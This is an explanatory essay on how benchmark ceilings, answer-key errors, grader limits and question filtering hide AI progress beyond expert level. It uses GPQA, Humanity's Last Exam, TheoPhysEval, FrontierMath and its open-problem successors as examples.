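# Benchmark ceilings and the measurement of AI progress beyond the best human experts

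## What a benchmark ceiling is and how it hides progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The score, like one on a standardized exam, stands in for an ability that nobody can observe directly. Benchmark results have influenced the field for decades. As John Pavlus recounts in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), weak results on a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, and a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom.

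A benchmark's ceiling is the score above which it no longer registers improvement, whatever the cause. People write the questions and answers for most benchmarks, and often do the grading. That works well while AI systems are weaker than those people. Once the systems are stronger, their scores may stop rising even as their abilities keep growing.

David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, illustrates the problem with chess. In 1970, the program Mac Hack VI won some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Manheim imagines researchers tracking progress from then on by asking grandmasters to grade programs' moves. He thinks the resulting rankings would have roughly matched the programs' real strength for decades. The method would have broken down in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters choose are not always the ones that win. A decade later, every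 engine would have been stronger than every grader, and the grades would have been meaningless.

Suppose the grandmasters' preferred move is truly the best one in 80% of hard positions. A program that always finds the best move would then score 80%, while one that copies the grandmasters exactly would score 100%. The researchers' chart would show scores rising as programs approached the grandmasters' level, flattening, and then falling. A reader would conclude that computer chess had stalled at grandmaster level.

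Chess avoided this ceiling because its ratings are computed from game results, so they can keep rising past the best human. Manheim worries about work that has no opponent or score, where evaluation relies on human judgment. He allows for exceptions, such as mathematical proofs, which others can check, and self-driving cars, whose accidents people can count. So measuring progress beyond the best experts depends a lot on whether the work produces results that don't rely on graders' opinions, and whether anyone records them.

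"Superhuman" is also ambiguous. *Superhuman isn't well specified* describes an AI that reads scans better than about 75% of radiologists. It is better than 99% of humans, since fewer than 1% of humans are radiologists, but many radiologists still beat it. For benchmark ceilings, the relevant meaning is better than the best human experts at the task. Definitions of superintelligence are stricter still. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, a standard for which nobody is going to collect a human score.

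### Why the size of the gains matters

Unseen progress matters most to forecasts of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Many of these forecasts start from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of the compute, a training run of the same size counts as three times as large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. They multiply these to get growth in effective compute of 11.25 times a year, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude.

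The ability increment is the gain in ability, in some stated unit, from a tenfold increase in effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates it at around 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a human profession, with "huge error bars". The same post forecasts something like six orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, the total gain would be 7.2, enough to take a system from just below the best researchers to about six standard deviations above them. If the increment shrank to 0.4 around expert level, the system would end the year less than two standard deviations above them. Much of the evidence for the larger figure comes from exams and contests that people also take, such as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the American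 law school admission test. The forecast then applies that figure well beyond the human range, where most tests can no longer measure ability.

### How steady progress comes to look flat

Test designers commonly relate ability to score with a logistic curve. The chance p that a system answers a question correctly depends only on the gap between its ability and the question's difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

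When a system's ability equals a question's difficulty, the system gets the question right half the time. In this example, ability rises in equal steps on a test of 200 equally difficult questions.

| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Gain from the last step, in points | Correct answers out of 200 | Gain divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 146 | 4.9 |
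| 2 | 88% | 15 | 176 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 191 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 196 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99% | 1 | 199 | 1.0 |

Every step adds the same amount of ability. The first is worth 46 extra correct answers and the last is worth about two.

A system can easily gain or lose two answers by luck. The standard error of a score (its typical chance variation) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score as a proportion and n is the number of questions. At 95% on 200 questions, it is about 1.5 points. A comparison of two systems includes the chance variation of both, which the last column of the table takes into account. By the usual statistical standard, a gain counts as real only if it is at least about 1.96 times its standard error, and the last two steps fall short. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of check, with a more cautious count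 of questions, to the first and fifth systems on a leaderboard. A test is saturated when the top systems score near its ceiling and can't be told apart statistically. By the paper's measure, nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks show strong signs of saturation.

A longer test helps, but the number of questions needed grows quickly. Under the same assumptions, separating step 4 from step 5 takes about 730 questions, separating step 5 from step 6 takes about 2,000, and each further step multiplies the number by roughly 2.7. A test with harder questions needs far fewer of them. Raising the difficulty by five units brings the system at step 5 back to 50%, where the test is most sensitive. But somebody has to be able to write those questions and know the answers.

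*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models the chance of success on a given task as a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Under this model, suppose a developer increases effective compute tenfold each year and gains one unit of ability each time. Its annual gains on the test are 23, 15, 7, 3 and 1 points, so its scores level off even though its ability is still growing at the same rate. But a developer whose ability stopped growing after the fourth year would publish nearly the same scores.

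Gregory Lewis (2026) makes the first of these points more generally in *General capability*, arguing that scores that slow down because they can't exceed 100% don't prove that AI progress is slowing. He also raises an objection that applies to the table. Its ability steps are equal only because it uses a logistic curve, and other curves fit benchmark data just as well but would space the same systems differently. Changing the curve mostly preserves the ranking of the systems, but not the size of the gaps between them, which is what the ability increment is supposed to measure. The table is therefore good evidence that a ceiling can hide progress, but no evidence of how much progress any real ceiling has hidden.

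Models that reach a benchmark's ceiling can still differ in ability, and their written solutions can show traces of the difference. Researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested this in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They took the questions from existing benchmarks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They kept only each newer model's correct solutions to these easy questions, so the scores were identical by construction. Then they tried to predict from these solutions how well each model would do on the harder questions. Across 16 models, an AI judge that compared pairs of solutions cut the prediction error to about a fifth of what it would be if they had guessed the earlier models' average for every model.

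The method cannot yet replace harder questions. In mathematics and science the judge failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten half-year periods tested, and judges calibrated on late-2024 models underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, the kind of sudden jump a forecaster would want to detect.

### Four causes of a ceiling

**The questions are not hard enough.** Every fixed test has a hardest question, and ability beyond what that question requires does not raise the score. The table shows this case, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses its title phrase for it: systems solve the easy items, then the hard ones, and then the benchmark's users retire it or game it.

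**Errors in the answer key**, the list of answers counted as correct, cap the score of a perfect system. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists recheck six physics benchmarks. One was CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. The physicists repaired 29 of the problems and dropped one, without changing the grading procedure. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, which left about 13 points of room for improvement, compared with the 39 suggested by the original score.

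**The grader cannot recognise better work.** In a trivial case, Ansari and colleagues found that the scoring program for PHYBench, another of the six, gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Human graders fail in ways that are harder to spot. Manheim imagines a system that finds cancers on scans where no human can see them. These findings would count as mistakes when compared with human labels, so the system's greater accuracy would lower its score. Someone could discover this by checking the patients' later diagnoses. Better treatment decisions could not be checked this way, because doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong to them and its outcome would never be observed. A milder version of the problem already appears in *GDPval* (2025), a test built on professional work, where human graders agreed with each other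 70.8% of the time and agreed most about the less capable models.

**The task itself allows no better result.** Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a competent opponent. Tasks with unclear answers also have such a limit. In GoEmotions, systems label the emotion in short texts, and people often disagree about the right label. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about 33% of the error on GoEmotions is irreducible.

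All four causes produce the same flat line in the scores, but they call for different responses. New questions fix the first but don't help with the third if the same people grade the answers. If the task has no room left for improvement, the flat line is accurate, although the system may still be improving at something else.

### Human level and saturation are different events

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same test under stated conditions. The score depends heavily on who those people were. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the baselines behind early claims of superhuman language understanding. For most tasks in SuperGLUE, a popular collection of language tests, the human score came from online workers who answered 100 sampled questions, with each answer decided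 by a majority vote among five of them. In the worst case, that sample was 3% of the questions the systems had to answer. On one task, the workers earned $3.60 an hour. A system that beats such a baseline has beaten those workers under those conditions, which is far short of beating the best expert.

Passing the human score is also weak evidence that a test can no longer measure improvement. On RACE, a set of reading questions from Chinese school English exams, the human baseline ranked 21st, almost 20 points behind the best system. That gap is far too wide to be noise on a test with thousands of questions, so the benchmark kept measuring improvement after systems passed the human score. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation partly for this reason. In automated essay grading, the human level and the test's ceiling can be calculated separately. *Has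 Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) calculates the highest agreement with the official marks that an ideal system could reach, given the noise in those marks. On two datasets, modern systems often agree with the marks better than two human raters agree with each other, but still fall below that limit.

Systems can also get similar scores well below any ceiling. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that the top ten AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, each solved 76% to 80% of the tasks and were statistically tied. Together the ten solved 91%, so some could do tasks that others could not. Akhtar and colleagues call a tie below the ceiling "stagnation". A better system may break such a tie, but it will not break a tie at the ceiling.

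Sometimes the scoring rule alone determines whether a test stops at human level. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which solutions can always be improved, and Dong and colleagues scored the same runs in two ways. By contest score, the top ten models fall into three statistically distinct groups. When the pass mark is the median human contestant's score, five models pass 39 of the 40 problems and all ten fall into a single group, although nearly half of all runs beat the median contestant. Epoch AI recommends optimization problems in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) because the test doesn't have to end when a system reaches any human baseline.

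Raising the pass mark is a poor fix for a benchmark ceiling. With the pass mark at the contest winner's score, the top ten split into two groups again, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 score zero on every problem. A single pass mark separates only the systems that perform near it. Comparing this year's gain with an earlier one requires measuring both on the same scale.

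## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam: questions written by experts

When a test becomes too easy, the usual response is to ask better-qualified people for harder questions. The recent history starts with MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 on a broad range of academic subjects. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected human scores on many benchmarks, lists MMLU scores of 34.5% for online crowd workers and 89.8% for experts, though the expert figure is an estimate by the test's designers. By early 2025, the best models scored above 90%, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for building a much harder exam. GPQA, a science test from 2023, was an earlier, smaller attempt at something similar.

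### GPQA: questions that outsiders can't look up

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. Other experts, who had or were working towards PhDs in the same field, then tried to answer them. So did skilled non-experts, who could search the web freely and spent over half an hour on average. The experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they spotted in retrospect. The non-experts got 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

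Developers usually report scores on a subset called GPQA Diamond. It has 198 questions, which both checking experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The Policy Lab lists three human baselines for it:

| Who answered the questions | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| People with a PhD in the question's field, or working towards one (original study) | 81.2% |
| PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% |
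| Skilled non-experts with a PhD in another field, or working towards one (original study) | 21.9% |

The 11-point gap between the two groups of experts probably has a lot to do with how the designers chose the subset. They kept questions that the original experts had got right and the original non-experts had got wrong, which raised the experts' scores and lowered the non-experts'. Applied strictly, this rule would have given the experts 100%, so the designers presumably made exceptions. The selection would also explain why the non-experts did worse than guessing. The designers didn't use the answers of OpenAI's recruits to choose the questions, so the recruits' 70% is the better estimate of how a new expert would do. But the groups may have differed in other ways. The Policy Lab warns that human baselines come from studies with very different sample sizes, incentives, time limits and tools.

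GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. About two years later, in the leaderboard data of Akhtar and colleagues, the top five models scored between 83% and 88%, above both groups of experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that announced that model in autumn 2026, reports scores of 96.0% for the model and between 92.6% and 94.6% for five others.

GPQA Diamond continued to measure gains well after models had passed the experts. GPT-6 Astra scores 15 points above one expert baseline and 26 above the other. The benchmark's ceiling is higher than the expert baselines because the answer key contains what the question writers already knew, while the experts who took the test had to work out the answers.

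Little of that room remains, since GPT-6 Astra missed about eight of the 198 questions. Its lead over the weakest of the other five models is about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, so all six are statistically tied. A later model would have to get at least 197 questions right to beat GPT-6 Astra by the usual standard of statistical significance. Even a model that answered every question correctly would fall short if the answer key had more than one error.

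### Humanity's Last Exam and its filter

Humanity's Last Exam is much broader, with 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. One asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a line of a Hebrew psalm. About a quarter are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. The organizers, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

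Before contributors could submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam, it was tested on several leading models of late 2024, including GPT-4o and o1. An exact-answer question could go forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model answered correctly. More than 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test and went on to human reviewers. Two rounds of review reduced these to the final 2,500.

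This filter guarantees a low starting score. Suppose contributors propose 1,000 questions. A model always gets 600 right, never gets 300 right, and has a one-in-five chance on each of the other 100. It would score about 62% on the full set. The filter removes the 600 easy questions and about 20 of the uncertain ones, which leaves about 380. When the same model takes the finished exam, it gets about 16 of the 80 remaining uncertain questions right and scores about 4%.

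The real scores at release looked much like this: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.0% for o1. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design", and they warn that small changes near zero say little about progress. The two highest scores, 8.5% and 13.4%, belonged to DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which the organizers had not used in the filter. (These two models took only the text questions.)

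The filter is also a weak guide to how hard the questions are for people, because no person had to fail a question for it to qualify. Reviewers could accept questions below graduate level as long as the models got them wrong, and could accept a handful on topics such as film and television trivia. The filter also removed questions that the models could answer, including some that most experts would find very hard. The exam therefore over-represents whatever the models of 2024 were bad at, so any comparison between those models and people is unfair to the models.

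Filtering also makes the first gains look bigger than they are. In the example above, a second model that is exactly as able as the first but has unrelated gaps would score about 62% on the filtered exam, where the first scored 4%. The effect is smaller for real models because they have many gaps in common. Still, some of the early rise on Humanity's Last Exam probably came from new models having different gaps from the models used to filter the questions.

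Scores rose quickly, but more slowly than Phan and colleagues had thought plausible when they suggested that models could exceed 50% by the end of 2025. In January 2026, the top score was 38.3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, according to *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026). By autumn 2026, the highest scores in OpenAI's table were 59.1% without tools and 65.0% with them.

Riemer and Peter argue that rising scores only show that models have got better at the kinds of questions in the exam, because developers now optimize for it. That could be part of the explanation, since the questions are public, but real progress would raise scores too. The organizers kept back a private set of questions to check for overfitting, and much higher scores on the public questions than on the private ones would be much better evidence for this view.

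### Who could be the human baseline?

Phan and colleagues report no human score for Humanity's Last Exam. *ReThinker* (2026) puts the average accuracy of human experts above 90%, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the organizers' audit, in which experts disagreed with about 15% of the official answers.

It isn't clear who would take the test. One person would need graduate-level knowledge of category theory, organic chemistry, Biblical Hebrew and about a hundred other subjects, so even a brilliant generalist would probably score very low. A panel with one expert per subject would do better, but many questions are narrower than a subject, and many ornithologists have presumably never thought about that hummingbird bone. Some questions draw on the contributor's own hands-on experiments, so the person best qualified to answer them may be the contributor, who already knows the answer.

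I think a score like 59% is far above what any individual would get and perhaps below what a well-chosen panel of specialists would get, but nobody has measured either. Someone would have to determine subject by subject whether a model is superhuman.

### Errors in the answer keys

Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam typically spent three to five minutes on a question, and the organizers did not expect them to verify an answer that would take longer to check. To find the errors that got through, the organizers ran two audits of 200 questions each and revised the exam after the first. In the second, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers after the question writers had a chance to reply. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found about 18% disagreement, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer counts as disagreement.

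If the experts are right in every case, a perfect system would score 84.6% on the whole exam. It would score 82% on the biology, chemistry and health questions, or 75% by the stricter count. The 15.4% comes from a sample of 200 questions and has a margin of error of about five points, so the implied ceiling for the whole exam is between about 80% and 90%. The true ceiling could be higher, because the official answer is sometimes right when an expert disputes it. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

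With a ceiling near 85%, the top score of 65.0% leaves about 20 points of room, rather than the 35 a reader would assume. Scores also become harder to interpret as they approach the ceiling, because a model can gain points by matching a wrong answer in the answer key.

The filter probably increased the share of questions with wrong official answers. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed questions have wrong official answers, and the models can answer 80% of the other 970. All 30 faulty questions pass the filter, along with 194 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 13% before human review begins. This way of building exams gets less reliable as models improve. If the models could answer 98% of the sound questions, only about 19 of those would pass, and around 60% of the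 remaining questions would be faulty.

GPQA Diamond's answer key seems much more accurate. GPT-6 Astra's answers match it on 96% of the questions, so at most about 4% of the key's answers can be wrong, unless the model has memorized wrong answers or makes the same mistakes as the question writers.

### TheoPhysEval: an expert test without a filter

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead asked specialists in many areas of theoretical physics for the hardest problems they could provide, and did not reject a problem just because AI could solve it. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters, so the new answer can't be guessed from the old one. The set contains 50 unpublished problems. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and specialists in neighbouring areas considerably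 longer.

GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly at an average cost of under $3 each. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 92%. After the final runs, an automated analysis found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so the answer key accepts each convention the models used. With only 50 problems, wrongly rejecting one answer lowers a system's score by two percentage points.

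These results are some evidence against the view that high exam scores mostly reflect optimization for public questions. As far as Chandra and colleagues know, none of the answers were public when they ran the test. They can't rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools while solving their problems. They conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. But solving these problems means applying known techniques to new cases, and physicists also have to construct theories and decide which questions are worth asking.

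TheoPhysEval was already close to its ceiling when it was released. It is still useful for comparing weaker systems, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 54%, but a successor to GPT-6 Astra could improve on only one problem. Without a filter, a new test written by leading experts may leave the best models almost no room to improve.

### How quickly tests saturate

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are among the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined for saturation. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the standard error of that gap:

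index = e^−(gap / standard error)²

The index is 1 if the two models have the same score and approaches 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, the method replaces the number of questions with its square root, so the 500 problems count as about 22. This gives a standard error of 3.4 points, so the gap of 1.0 point is 0.296 standard errors, and the index is e^−(0.296²), or 0.92.

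Humanity's Last Exam had an index of only 0.22, because 11.4 points separated the first- and fifth-ranked models at the time. The same formula gives about 0.90 for GPQA Diamond when applied to the scores in OpenAI's table.

Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reach that level, including 14 at 0.9 or above. The count depends heavily on the square-root rule. When they used the full number of questions instead, the benchmarks ranked similarly, but more than four-fifths moved to a different one of the five saturation categories. The study is therefore better evidence of how saturated the benchmarks are relative to each other than of how many are highly saturated.

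The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so a high value can mean either saturation or stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorted benchmarks by type of task and found that the highly saturated mathematics tests all had top scores near 100%. Most writing tests, and some question-answering tests with ambiguous questions, had levelled off well below that.

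Akhtar and colleagues also looked at what makes a test last:

- **Age.** Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant by itself. In a joint analysis of all the factors, though, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects, with older and smaller tests more saturated.
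- **Expert authorship.** Tests by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. The authors warn that age confounds this comparison, because crowdsourced tests are older on average. It also confounds the comparison between English and multilingual tests.
- **Hidden test data.** Tests with hidden questions were about as saturated as public ones. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions, which is too few to rule out a substantial benefit.

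The advantage of expert authorship may also be temporary. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, is one of the paper's examples of an expert-made benchmark that had resisted saturation. In OpenAI's more recent table, five models score between 97.5% and 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* differs from Akhtar and colleagues on hidden data. It recommends that benchmark owners protect their pools of questions and keep renewing them, since published questions can end up in training data. The two positions are compatible if hiding questions prevents memorization but doesn't help when the questions are too easy.

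### Who can write the next exam?

Humanity's Last Exam was cheap to make. Its prize fund was $500,000, or $200 per question, and most contributors' questions won no money. Repeating the exercise would be much harder if the questions had to be ones that today's models fail. GPT-6 Astra failed one of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval. At that rate, an exam of 2,500 questions would require 125,000 candidate questions. If each took an expert a day to write, that would be about 500 years of full-time work. This is only a rough illustration, since one failure is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and experts who could test their questions on the model as they wrote would get better at finding ones it fails.

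*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that the people who can write such questions are scarce, because the work requires deep expertise, an understanding of how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. Its evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals who do AI training and evaluation work through the platform micro1. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost no premium.

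These figures support the claim that expert judgment is scarce, but they come from a company that supplies such experts, and they cover many kinds of work besides writing exam questions. A 50% premium is also a small obstacle for a large AI developer. If money were the only problem, developers could probably keep buying harder questions for some time.

Other obstacles are harder to overcome with money. Experts have good reasons to keep their best problems for their own papers, and Chandra and colleagues advised contributors to publish important results directly. They also found that some fields of physics are much better suited than others to hard calculations with checkable answers.

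The more basic limit is that someone has to know the answer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models the cost of a question as rising ever more steeply with its difficulty, but it assumes that questions of any difficulty can be bought. Once an AI model can answer everything that the best experts can, they can't write a question that is beyond it and also supply a reliable answer, however much they are paid. Harder tests would then need unsolved problems and a way to recognize a correct solution.

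## FrontierMath and unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the most promising subject for a test without a human ceiling because it has many unsolved problems and a computer can often confirm a new solution. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in 2024, was the first step toward such a test. Its problems were meant to be hard enough to challenge the best mathematicians, but their answers were already known.

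### FrontierMath and its tiers

FrontierMath has 338 original problems written by expert mathematicians, and all but twelve are private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295 of the problems and range roughly from undergraduate to research level. The other 43 form Tier 4, a later addition of exceptionally difficult research problems.

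A computer grades the answers. The AI system can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. Automatic grading prevents disagreement between graders, but the mathematicians still have to supply the right answers. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the test.

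OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This is a reason for some caution about the scores of OpenAI's models, although models from Anthropic, which has no such access, also do very well.

### The human competition

In March 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to measure how well people do on FrontierMath. About 40 strong undergraduates and specialists, in eight teams, had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions. They could search the web and write code, but not use generative AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares their results with those of o4-mini, an OpenAI model of the time. The model solved five questions, or 22%, and the average team solved 19%, a difference of less than one question. Between them, the teams solved eight questions, or 35%.

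The 35% combines the teams' eight attempts at each question, while o4-mini had one, and no single team achieved that score. In other ways, the figure understates what people can do. About half of the participants were undergraduates, and no team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields. Each team had about 12 minutes per question if it worked on them one at a time, but a typical problem on the test takes an expert hours.

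Epoch AI also adjusted the results for the full test's mix of difficulty, which raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined teams' score to 52%. But the same adjustment predicts a score of 37% for o4-mini on the full test, and its actual score was 19%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab uses the unadjusted 35% as one of only two scores that place a "Committee of Domain Experts" on its ability scale, so an unreliable number has a large influence on that placement.

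### Scores up to late 2026

| Model | When | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2025 | 19% | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | late 2025 | – | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | mid-2026 | – | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | mid-2026 | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | – | 97.6% |

The GPT-5 Pro result comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the mid-2026 scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5 Pro was tested before Epoch AI corrected the problems, which accounts for part of the rise but can't account for most of it. The corrections and removals affected 19 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, and even if GPT-5 Pro had solved all 19, its score would have been only about 50%.

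By mid-2026, models had passed every version of the human baseline, and the test was still measuring improvement. It now has very little room left to do so, because GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems and a successor could gain only one more. OpenAI itself describes the tier as saturated.

Mathematicians had sorted the problems by difficulty, but Fable 5 did as well on Tier 4 as on the easier tiers. At least for that model, their difficulty ratings no longer predicted which problems it would get wrong.

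### Tests made of unsolved problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched as a pilot in January 2026 and expanded to 50 problems in July, has no answer key. Mathematicians have seriously tried to solve its problems and failed. Each requires an answer that is hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer cannot feasibly try every possible grid, but it can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in a proposed grid. Epoch AI calls the checking program for each problem a verifier.

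An editorial board of three mathematicians rated the problems in advance, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough". Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines a breakthrough as a result that the median mathematician would want to know about even if it were outside their area.

AI systems soon began solving these problems. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a 2019 conjecture that the two mathematicians behind it had tried several times to prove without success. Epoch AI later decided the problem wasn't notable enough and removed it. In August 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 and credited three people and the company's model, Claude.

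The same month, another team solved a problem about M23, a group of symmetries that nobody had managed to realize using a polynomial with rational coefficients. One team member said it was "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI at first counted this as a human solution, but in September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously.

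Models don't get percentage scores on Open Problems, because Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it. A perfect score may be impossible anyway. Epoch AI roughly guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution the verifiers could accept.

Most open problems in mathematics require a proof, not an object, so a verifier of this kind can't check their solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom require proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Their test has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 that were still open in August 2026. A human solution to each had to merit a paper in a high-level journal.

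Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four settled none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled three more.

Other collections involve different compromises. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes OEIS Open, which has 492 conjectures about integer sequences, many of uncertain importance. It also describes First Proof, which uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so every problem is known to be solvable and its difficulty is roughly known. But the organizers needed thirty expert referees to grade 39 solutions, and at least one AI system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

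### Checking the famous proofs of 2026

The best-known AI proofs of 2026 came from outside these tests. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. The proof was released with a four-page note and no conventional paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). It was 17 million lines of Lean, and a person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

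Nobody had to. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later on the basis of four checks:

- **The statement.** The formal version of the hypothesis must mean what mathematicians mean by it. People had already written that version for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, and experts had vetted it.
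- **The code.** Dozens of people compiled the whole library without errors.
- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- **The logic.** Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepted every step. So did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check on all 175,187 files and found no errors. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Understanding the proof is taking much longer than checking it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide from 22 November, written with the help of three AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

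The Unique Games Conjecture, from 2002, is about puzzles with many constraints. Each constraint links two variables, and the value of one fixes the value of the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that no efficient method can tell puzzles in which 99% of the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which at most 1% can, unless every problem in the class NP can also be solved efficiently. It makes the same claim for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of it by an internal model, with a Lean certificate, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*.

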